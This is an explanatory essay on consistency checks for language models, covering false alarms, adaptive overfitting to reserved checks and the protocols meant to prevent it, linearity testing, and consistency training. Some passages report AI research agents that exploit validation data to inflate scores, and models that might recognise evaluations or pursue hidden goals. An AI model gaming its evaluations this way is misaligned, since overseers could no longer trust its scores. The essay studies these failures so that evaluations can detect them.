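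Cho and colleagues found far more errors. On average, 18% of their tests reported a violation. They read 967 of the reported violations, spread evenly across models, tasks and relations, and judged only 62% to be real mistakes by the model. The most common problem was a faulty change to the input. For example, a program that inserts spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and the test required the same answer as before. In other cases, the software that compared the answers was wrong. It reported a violation when a model gave "son" once and "successor" once for the relation between Charles I and Charles II, although both can be correct. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) presents the generator as a tool for developers and researchers, who would also get false reports from it.

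Rerunning failed tests does not remove the false alarms. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests, 21% of the real mistakes and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. The figure was 46% for false alarms caused by a faulty input, because the fault is present in every run. Reading the failed items is more reliable and takes little time when there are few, but it will not reveal faulty items that the model passed.

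An adversary makes the problem worse, since a faulty item is an easy way to make a good model fail. Suppose an adversary searches 10,000 candidate items, 2% of them faulty, and the model fails 80% of the faulty items and 0.1% of the sound ones. The adversary would find about 160 false alarms and 10 real violations. This could not happen in the chess experiment, because a program can rotate a board exactly. With items in ordinary language, a person or a trusted model has to check the items the adversary finds. A developer who trained on all 170 without checking them would mostly be teaching the model to satisfy relations that do not hold.

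## How long does a reserved check last once its results guide decisions?

A developer can keep a relation out of every loss function and still optimize for it. Suppose a team trains a forecaster, scores it on a reserved relation, changes the training recipe and trains again, keeping the change only if the score rises. After twenty rounds, the recipe consists largely of changes that raised the score. The earlier argument for discarding failed models assumed that each new attempt was a random draw, which is no longer true once the score influences what the team tries next.

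The team may end up with a model that happens to do well on the particular items in the check, or with a method that works only for the reserved relation. Statisticians have developed good protection against fitting the items, but it doesn't stop a developer from fitting the relation.

### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose 20 models each have a true pass rate of 80% on a reserved relation, and the developer scores each on 200 items. Chance spreads the scores around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 85%. A developer who picks that model and reports its score overstates its pass rate by about five points, even though nobody trained on the check.

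With 100 models, the best score would be about 87%. With 2,000 items, the best of 20 would score just under 82%. The effect is smaller if the models tend to fail the same items, as similarly built models often do.

The remedy is to test the winner again on newly generated items, where it will score 80% on average.

### Why the usual error bound stops applying

If the developer chooses the models before seeing any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the scores can be. For one model and n independent items, the chance that the score misses the true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to d, the chance of error one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

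ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) ).

With 20 models, 200 items and d = 5%, every score is within 12.9 points of its true value. This bound grows slowly with the number of models, reaching 16.3 points for 1,000 models. Quadrupling the number of items halves the bound.

Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that this bound no longer applies when the developer uses earlier scores to choose a model. With different items, the developer would have seen different scores and built different models. A valid bound therefore has to cover every model the developer might have built, not just the 20 that exist.

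If the developer sees exact scores on 200 items, each score has 201 possible values. The twentieth model depends on nineteen earlier scores, so there are up to 201¹⁹, or about 10⁴⁴, possible versions of it. Using this number as k gives an error of 51 points, which is useless. If the developer learns only whether each model beat the best so far, there are about a million possible models in all, and the bound is 21 points. (Both figures assume that the developer's reaction to any given series of answers does not otherwise depend on the items.)

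A reserved test set can give inflated scores once its results guide decisions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples set aside for testing. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set.

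For 10,001 models chosen in advance, one for each attribute plus the final classifier, the bound would have been about 2.5 points, but the actual error was over 13 points. Each attribute had a slight chance correlation with the labels in the holdout set, and the analyst had added up 500 of these correlations.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For a reserved relation, the developer would have some open items to inspect, while the evaluator kept other items of the same relation hidden. The open items play the part of the training set in the original algorithm. The evaluator also sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget. For each model the developer submits, the algorithm does the following:

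1. If the budget has run out, give no answer.
2. Otherwise, compute the model's score on the open items and on the hidden ones.
3. Add random noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two scores.
4. If the gap is within the noisy threshold, return the score on the open items.
5. If the gap is larger, return the score on the hidden items with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

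Suppose a model passes 90% of the open items and 88% of the hidden ones. The evaluator will probably report 90%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the next model passes 95% and 84%, the evaluator will report a score near 84%, and the budget shrinks. Testing models that do equally well on both sets uses almost none of the budget, so an evaluator can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal a large gap.

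The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a dataset while revealing very little about any single record. Here it prevents the developer from combining many answers to work out which hidden items a model passes.

By the paper's formulas, the proven guarantee requires about 55 million holdout examples to keep 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, if up to ten large gaps are allowed. But Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these settings for direct use. In their simulation, a threshold of four points and much less noise prevented the overfitting with 10,000 holdout examples.

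The open and hidden items must test the same relation. If an evaluator compared scores on a trained relation with scores on a reserved one, every model whose training failed to transfer would use up some of the budget, even if it had not overfitted to any items.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions where contestants submit models repeatedly and watch a public ranking. It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

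Suppose the step is two points and four models in a row pass 80.5%, 81.2%, 79.0% and 84.8% of the items. The developer sees 80%, 80%, 80% and 84%. Starting from 80%, the announced score can rise at most ten times, however many models the developer submits. This keeps the number of possible sequences of announced scores small, so the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

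The step has to be larger when there are fewer items. With 200 items, the top scorer among 20 equally good models could easily beat the first one by more than two points, and the Ladder would report an improvement. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant.

Some of the protection can be lost when several teams see results from the same check. *The Ladder* suggests keeping a separate record for each team, but under the bound in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items this requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory whose teams share what they learn should therefore treat them as a single developer.

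Reporting each relation separately weakens the Ladder further, because a model that is not the best overall may be the best on some relation or combination of relations. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that if users can weight the criteria however they like, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the number needed to answer arbitrary adaptive questions. But if every comparison uses just one criterion, the number of possible record scores grows only in proportion to the number of criteria.

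They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their program generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, kept the rules that seemed to do well, and combined them by majority vote. In one condition, the program received a score only when a rule set a new overall record. In the other, it received the scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. A false winner ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The program produced one in 48.5% of trials when it received only record overall scores and in 95.2% when it received task scores.

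An average over relations can hide a shortcut, as the invented transfer matrix showed, but giving developers the score for every relation makes a coherence test unreliable sooner. An evaluator can reduce this conflict by giving developers very little detail while they are still choosing between models, and publishing the full results afterwards.

### How fast do test sets wear out?

In ordinary research, reusing a test set often reduces its reliability much less than it could in the worst case. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. They drew 30 training configurations at random, then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the two had the same test score in 48% of comparisons, nearly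 always because they were the same configuration.

Choosing configurations on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and model type in the main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when the researchers tuned every model on the test set, although tuning only some models that way would favour them. Because the configurations were random, the experiment measures the effect of picking the best-scoring one, but not the effect of using each score to shape the next attempt.

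Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI research agents that repeatedly changed their training code in response to validation results on eight tasks. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per model, indicating whether it beat the previous best, did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better.

The agents could still overfit badly when encouraged to. The researchers gave some of them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the agents recorded an improvement, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data.

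To expose this, Bertran and colleagues compressed each agent's strategy into a short prompt, usually 32 or 64 tokens, and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. Genuine improvements mostly carried over to the new agent, while gains from exploiting the validation data disappeared. The test distinguished honest results from exploitative ones with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

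### Fitting the relation instead of the items

A method can be tailored to one kind of relation and still pass all of these safeguards. For example, the instruction "Move every forecast towards 50%" fits easily into 32 tokens. A new agent could follow it without seeing the check, and the resulting forecaster would do better on both old and new AndOr items. Thresholdout and the Ladder would correctly measure the improvement, because the model does satisfy AndOr more often. They protect the estimate of how a model does on items of a given kind, but they don't test whether that kind represents coherence in general.

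Choosing a method by its result on one relation therefore still produces a selection effect. Suppose 20 training methods each have an average pass rate of 80% across a wide range of relations, but their true rates on individual relations vary around that average with a standard deviation of five points. A developer who picks the best method on one reserved relation will get a true pass rate of about 89% there and still about 80% elsewhere. Testing on a million items would not remove the difference, because 89% is the method's true pass rate on that relation.

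Choosing by the average over four independent relations would reduce the inflation from nine points to about five. The reduction depends on the number of relations, and evaluators have far fewer relations than items. It may also be smaller if some of the four relations entail others or share a shortcut.

Developers can also fit a relation on purpose. A team that sees a poor score on the And relation may guess that the model overestimates the chance of two events both happening, and add training examples about joint events. The And relation is then no longer usefully reserved, even though the team has trained on none of the check's items.

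A method chosen by its score can still work beyond the benchmarks used to choose it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that raised scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The ten problems studied included deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests measured safety rather than logical consistency, but they show why an evaluator should check how broadly a method works using tests the search did not use.

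### What laboratories have disclosed

Published accounts from AI companies show that they use evaluation results to guide training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, then used what it had learned to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment. This is a sensible response, but a good result on the new evaluations then mainly shows that the fix worked on the known problem.

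Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report includes an appendix on how early alignment evaluations influenced training. Such disclosures are useful because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a good score came before or after developers acted on the test's results.

Developers can also accidentally train on a signal they meant to keep out of the loss function. OpenAI aims not to grade models' written-out reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. It has acknowledged that it accidentally graded some of this reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

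Two pilots announced in 2026 address access to evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which staff of Transluce, a research organization, review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations on site. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. Hiding the items from the developer would prevent direct training on them, but the developer could still select models by their scores if it received the scores and could try again.

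A model may also learn about an evaluation from public documents. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) proposes filtering details of specific evaluations and oversight methods out of a model's initial training data. Cam works with the research group Geodesic, which is running experiments on the idea. Cam acknowledges that the case for it so far rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments. Filtering would make it harder for a model to recognize a test, but developers could still use the test's results to choose training methods.

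OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. With several kinds of evidence, a method chosen for its score on one is less likely to look good on all of them, provided the developer does not use them all to choose the method.

### A working protocol

A developer can limit both kinds of fitting by dividing relations into three sets before training begins. The division should follow families of relations, since several relations between unconditional probabilities entail one another. Here is one way to do it for a forecaster:

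| Set | Example relations | What developers learn | When they read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Negation, But and the other relations between unconditional events | Everything, including failed items | At any time |
| Validation | Cond, CondCond and ExpEvidence | Whether the average pass rate clearly improved | At a few planned points |
| Final | Whether choices between uncertain payoffs fit the stated probabilities | The full results, after the decision | Once |

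The developer trains on some development relations and uses the rest to find shortcuts and measure transfer. Someone outside the training team evaluates the model on the validation and final sets, using new items each time where possible. That person also checks beforehand that known shortcuts fail on the final set and that the original model's score leaves room for improvement.

Suppose the validation set has 3,000 independent items, and the team reads it 12 times. If the team learns only whether each model beat the previous best by the required step, the error bound has to cover at most 4,095 possible models and is 4.5 points with 95% confidence. The bound would be 3.2 points for 12 models chosen in advance, and about 12 points if the team saw exact pass rates. Using new items for each reading would remove most of this problem, but the team could still gradually fit its methods to conditional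 probabilities, so it needs a final set of a different kind.

The evaluator should log every reading, recording the date, the model, who saw the result, how much detail they saw and what they changed afterwards. The log must include abandoned models, because the selection effect depends on how many models the team tried, not how many it reported. Automatic readings also count. If software scores ten checkpoints in each of 20 training runs and puts the results on a shared screen, the team has had 200 readings, even if nobody remembers using them. For an AI research agent, the log should cover every result that enters its context.

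Before opening the final set, the team freezes the model, sets the passing mark and decides what will happen if the model fails. Testing the model once on 3,000 items then gives a score with an error bound of about 2.5 points, however many times the team used the other sets. If the model fails and the team looks into why, the final set becomes development material for the next attempt.

A pass also makes the final set less useful, because the team will probably build its next model with the same methods. The safest policy is to retire a final set after reading its results once, whatever they are, and move its relations to the validation or development set. Writing new items for the same relations cannot restore the set, since the team now knows which kind of relation it tests and which method passed. New relations are scarce, so a developer with only one unread set left should save it for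 a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as releasing a model's weights.

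## Can a check that was optimized against still certify anything?

The answer depends on what a pass is supposed to certify. An evaluator may want to know whether the trained relation holds across a model's answers, whether the answers are consistent in general, or whether they are right. Random spot checks can still certify that the trained relation holds, after any amount of training. Certifying the other two requires further assumptions or evidence from outside the check.

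### Certifying the relation itself

For some relations, a theorem guarantees what a pass means, whatever the developer did beforehand. The best-known example is the linearity test, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1993. They were working on how to find out whether a program computes the function it is meant to compute (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*).

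Suppose a program f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. It is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function returns 1 if the number of ones at certain positions in the string is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, if f uses the first and third of three bits, then f(110) = 1 and f(011) = 1. The two strings add up to 101, and f(101) = 0, which equals 1 + 1.

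The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof that if the equation holds for at least a share 1 − ε of all pairs, then f agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs. For each linear function, let c be the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. The squares of these numbers, one for each linear function, add up to 1, and the share of pairs that satisfy the equation is

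½ + ½ Σ c³.

Because the squares sum to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most the largest c. A pass rate of 1 − ε therefore requires some c of at least 1 − 2ε, which means agreement on at least 1 − ε of the inputs.

The proof makes no assumption about where the program came from, so it holds even if a developer trained the program on billions of such triples. As calculated earlier, 300 random items without a violation put the violation rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Here, that means the program matches a linear function on about 99% of inputs, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024), about 1/ε trials are enough to detect a program that is ε away from linear, and no tester can do it with substantially fewer.

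Unlike in the earlier examples, training therefore cannot push the likelihood ratio towards 1. A program that differs from every linear function on more than 10% of inputs has less than a one in 50 trillion chance of passing 300 random trials, while a linear program always passes. A developer can make the program pass reliably only by making it nearly linear.

The linearity test is powerful because linearity ties each input to all the others. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that a global violation necessarily causes many local ones. Negation is a much weaker check because it ties each question only to its opposite. Among 1,024 yes-or-no questions that form 512 opposite pairs, 2⁵¹² sets of answers satisfy negation. There are also 1,024 ten-bit strings, but only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions on them are linear.

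Even after a forecaster has been optimized against the negation check, an evaluator can use new, randomly sampled questions to certify that it satisfies negation on questions of that kind. A forecaster that computes its answer to a negated question as one minus its answer to the original does satisfy negation. That method is a trick only if the evaluator wanted a pass to show something more than consistency under negation.

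### Do language models meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes that the program is fixed before the tester draws the inputs, that each answer depends only on its own input, and that the inputs are uniformly random.

Developers can meet the first condition by freezing a model's weights. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) makes the same assumption. If evaluators collect their data after training and nobody changes the model during the evaluation, independent random samples are enough to prevent the model from overfitting to the test questions. However, a model that searches the web or stores memories can change its answers while its weights stay the same, so the evaluator has to freeze or disable those features too. If the developer and the evaluator do not trust each other, they can generate the questions from a public number that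 is hard to guess in advance, such as a lottery result (Couteau et al., 2026).

Language models often sample their answers, so they may give different answers to the same question. The theorem still holds if each answer is an independent draw. The same proof then shows that the answers match a linear function most of the time, averaged over questions and draws.

Keeping the answers independent takes more care. A program that sees x, y and x + y together can answer the first two at random and make the third answer their sum. It will pass every trial without being close to any linear function. Language models can also make their answers consistent when they see related questions together, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. Paleka and colleagues avoided this by asking each question separately, which is enough if the model has no memory of earlier calls.

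An evaluator who can reach the model only through the developer's server cannot be sure that the server handles each call independently. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* describes a safeguard due to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser. The evaluator sends all the questions to one respondent and one randomly chosen question to a second, which sees nothing else. Suppose the respondents are isolated copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the first copy changes one of three answers to fit the others, comparing its answer with the second copy's will reveal the change one time in three. Programs that adapt to earlier questions are a large enough problem that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) treated them separately in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*.

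Forecasting checks are furthest from meeting the requirement of random inputs. In the linearity test, x + y is a uniformly random string, so a program given only x + y cannot detect that it is part of a test. But a forecaster can easily recognize "Will both of the following happen?" as a compound question. A question generator also cannot sample uniformly from everything people might ask. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) reviews extensions of the linearity test to other kinds of input and describes testers for several other properties that work when the input distribution is unknown. The guarantee is still relative to the distribution the inputs come from.

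One experiment could show that these conditions fail in practice. If a frozen model passed several hundred fresh items, each asked in isolation, but then repeatedly failed far more than 1% of new batches from the same generator, the spot checks would not have certified even that the relation holds.

### Does passing many different checks take a picture of the world?

General coherence is a much broader claim. Paleka and colleagues expect that satisfying a variety of checks is "difficult without a consistent world model". They don't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to need three premises:

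1. No easy behaviour satisfies all the checks.
2. A model that has to satisfy them all will find it easier to answer from one picture of the world than to learn a separate rule for each relation.
3. A model that answers from one picture on the tested relations will also do so on untested ones.

If all three are true, a pass remains good evidence of general coherence even after training on the checks.

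Whether an easy behaviour exists depends on more than the number of relations. Always answering 50% fails But and Cond, so including those two rules it out. But another shortcut can pass all ten relations. Suppose a forecaster gives sensible answers to simple questions but treats all events as unrelated, so that it multiplies their probabilities:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the prime minister resign? | 30% |
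| Will there be an early election? | 30% |
| Will both happen? | 9% |
| Will at least one happen? | 51% |
| Will there be an early election without a resignation? | 21% |
| If the prime minister resigns, will there be an early election? | 30% |
| If the prime minister does not resign, will there be an early election? | 30% |

These answers satisfy AndOr, since 30 + 30 = 51 + 9, and But, since 51 = 30 + 21. They also satisfy Cond, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The forecaster that only ignored conditions failed Cond on related events because its answer to "both" still reflected the connection between them. This one ignores the connection in every answer, so its answers don't conflict. If it also gives paraphrases the same answer and never rates an event as more likely than one that follows from it, it passes all ten relations on questions like these.

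The evaluator can catch this forecaster by asking about logically linked events. If it gives 20% to a resignation by June and 30% to a resignation by December, it multiplies them and gives 6% to both. The right figure is 20%, because a resignation by June is also a resignation by December. When events have no such link, as with a resignation and an election, the laws of probability don't require one to make the other more likely. The forecaster's answers are then coherent, and only evidence about the world can show that they are wrong.

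Whether one picture is easier to learn than many rules seems to depend on how developers train the model. Detkov and Thomson's networks learned the consequences of a rule only when the training made them combine steps. Rewarding a forecaster for consistent answers may or may not force it to combine what it knows in this way.

The transfer results give little support to the third premise, since correcting forecasts for negation and training on outcomes each made consistency worse on some relations. These are not direct tests of the premise, because neither involved training a model for consistency. The forecasting experiments also optimized at most three relations at once, while the expectation is about a wide variety of relations.

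Paleka and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer. A developer could train a model on ArbitrageForecaster's corrected forecasts, apply the corrections to the new model, and repeat, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by learning from its own search results. If models trained this way on many relations, including ones with logically linked events, did no better than a matched control on a reserved family such as spending choices, that would count heavily against Paleka and colleagues' expectation.

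### The case for optimizing consistency directly

In *Position*, Itamar Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train on consistency because ordinary training, which scores one answer at a time, cannot express what they want. Some faults are visible only across several answers. For example, a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer the model gives when the user expresses the opposite view.

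Their objective uses a function φ that equals 0 when a set of answers satisfies the relation and −1 when it does not. In one version, the developer chooses the weights θ to maximize

L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where L measures ordinary performance, such as how well the model predicts correct answers, E is the average over sampled answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Pres and colleagues hope that the benefit will spread beyond the trained relations, just as instruction tuning on some kinds of instruction teaches models to follow others, but they report no experiment that tests this. Bias-augmented training offers some support, since training on many wordings of one cue roughly tripled the gain on reserved cues compared with a single wording. Researchers could test the analogy by training separate models on one, three and six relations, with the same total number of examples. If transfer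 to a reserved family did not grow with the number of relations, the analogy would fail.

They concede that training on consistency alone can have degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself but is of little use. They propose either training jointly on ordinary objectives or adding consistency training afterwards, with limits on how far the model may drift from its original behaviour.

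The effect of joint training depends on λ, the weight on consistency violations. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.19 and breaks the negation relation on 20% of items. If the Brier score is the ordinary objective, the forecaster's total penalty is 0.19 + 0.2λ. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 with no violations, so it scores better once λ exceeds 0.3. A smaller λ avoids this particular shortcut but also puts less pressure on the model to be consistent.

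Yuan and colleagues' model, trained for both accuracy and consistency, shows that joint training can avoid degenerate solutions, at least on the kinds of question it covers. The forecaster that multiplies probabilities would lose no accuracy on simple questions, because its answers to those are unchanged. To penalize that forecaster, the developer would need outcomes for compound or conditional questions.

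Pres and colleagues say that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty, and that developers still need to test whether a model trained for consistency is deceptive or aware of its situation. They also discuss the objection that strong demands for consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. This might help it recognize when it is being evaluated, which would make other tests less reliable too. They reply that deception is harder to sustain when a model must stay consistent across many kinds of question. Neither the objection nor the reply has been tested experimentally.

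### The case for discounting a measure used in training

A stricter view is that a measure should no longer count as evidence once developers have trained on it. MacDermott's argument for keeping tests out of training lends some support to this view, though the reply to him shows that such training can still produce better models. Talwar (2026) states the problem most exactly in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, which covers evaluations in general. The question there is what an evaluator can learn from test questions that the developer may have used in training.

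Suppose the old test questions account for 5% of what users ask. Two models answer all of them correctly, but one also gets everything else right and the other gets it all wrong, so their true accuracies are 100% and 5%. An evaluator who sees only their answers to the old questions cannot tell them apart and has to give both the same estimate, which will be off by at least 47.5 points for one of them.

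Talwar proves that such questions can evaluate a model accurately only if a fairly small set of inputs makes up most of what the model will face. This is sometimes true. In a collection of Reddit comments, 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences. Testing a text-to-speech program on those words would therefore cover most of what it has to read, even if the developer had trained it on all of them.

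Fresh check items avoid this problem for the trained relation, because the developer has not seen them, but they don't test other relations. A coherent forecaster and one that always answers 50% both satisfy negation on every item, so no number of new negation items can distinguish them. To that extent the strict view is right, and the evaluator needs a relation that only the coherent forecaster satisfies.

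Chen and colleagues followed a similar rule when they chose held-out benchmarks for their AI agents' safety work. Each had to involve the same failure mechanism as the benchmark the agents had optimized against. They held out some of a benchmark's games for power seeking, used another dataset for hallucination, and used another task format for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads). They chose this rule because one fault can arise through several mechanisms, and fixing one may not fix the others. A good held-out score therefore shows that the fix works in new situations, but the fault may still arise through another mechanism.

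Some good scores remain informative after training, as the linearity test shows, so the strict view goes too far if it treats them all as worthless. Failures can also remain informative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, warns that its own framework is weaker if every score can be reinterpreted as a failure of the measure. It asks researchers to state in advance which observations would count against their explanation. For consistency checks, one such observation would be that scores on fresh items for a relation distinguish accurate from inaccurate forecasters about as well among forecasters trained on that relation as among untrained ones.

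### From coherent answers to right ones

Even the linearity test does not determine which linear function a program computes. A program that always returns 0 passes every trial. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* therefore treats the test as a first step, followed by tests of whether the function is the right one.

When the relation is this restrictive, known answers can show whether the program is correct even if the developer trained on them. Talwar proves this by combining the known answers with new questions whose answers nobody needs to know. Suppose the evaluator has 120 random 100-bit strings with their correct outputs, and the program has memorized them all but computes the wrong linear function on every other string. The program scores 100% on the known answers and passes almost every linearity trial, but it is wrong on half of all inputs.

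The evaluator can avoid the memorized answers. To find the value of the program's underlying linear function at a string x, the evaluator picks a random string y and adds the program's answers for y and x + y. Since y and x + y are each random strings, the program is very unlikely to have memorized either one. O'Donnell proves that if the program is within 1% of a linear function, this procedure gives that function's value at least 98% of the time. Repeating it with new choices of y and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

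If the recovered values match all 120 known answers, the underlying function is almost certainly correct. Any wrong linear function agrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so its chance of matching 120 random answers is 2⁻¹²⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ linear functions, so the chance that at least one wrong function matches all 120 is less than one in a million. This bound holds even though the developer knew the answers, because it covers every linear function the developer could have chosen. Talwar shows that the evaluator still needs enough known answers to determine the function, which here means roughly 100.

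Forecasting has no such structure. If twenty events are logically independent, the outcomes of nineteen do not determine the twentieth. A coherent forecaster with false beliefs about the world can therefore match the known outcomes and still be wrong about the rest. The evaluator cannot rule this out with outcomes the developer trained on, so new ones are needed.

Africa and Mani recommend correcting a model's stable faults before consistency training and searching for misbehaviour again afterwards. They did not test scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, but they expect it to be a coherent fault, like the sycophancy that their consistency training often strengthened.
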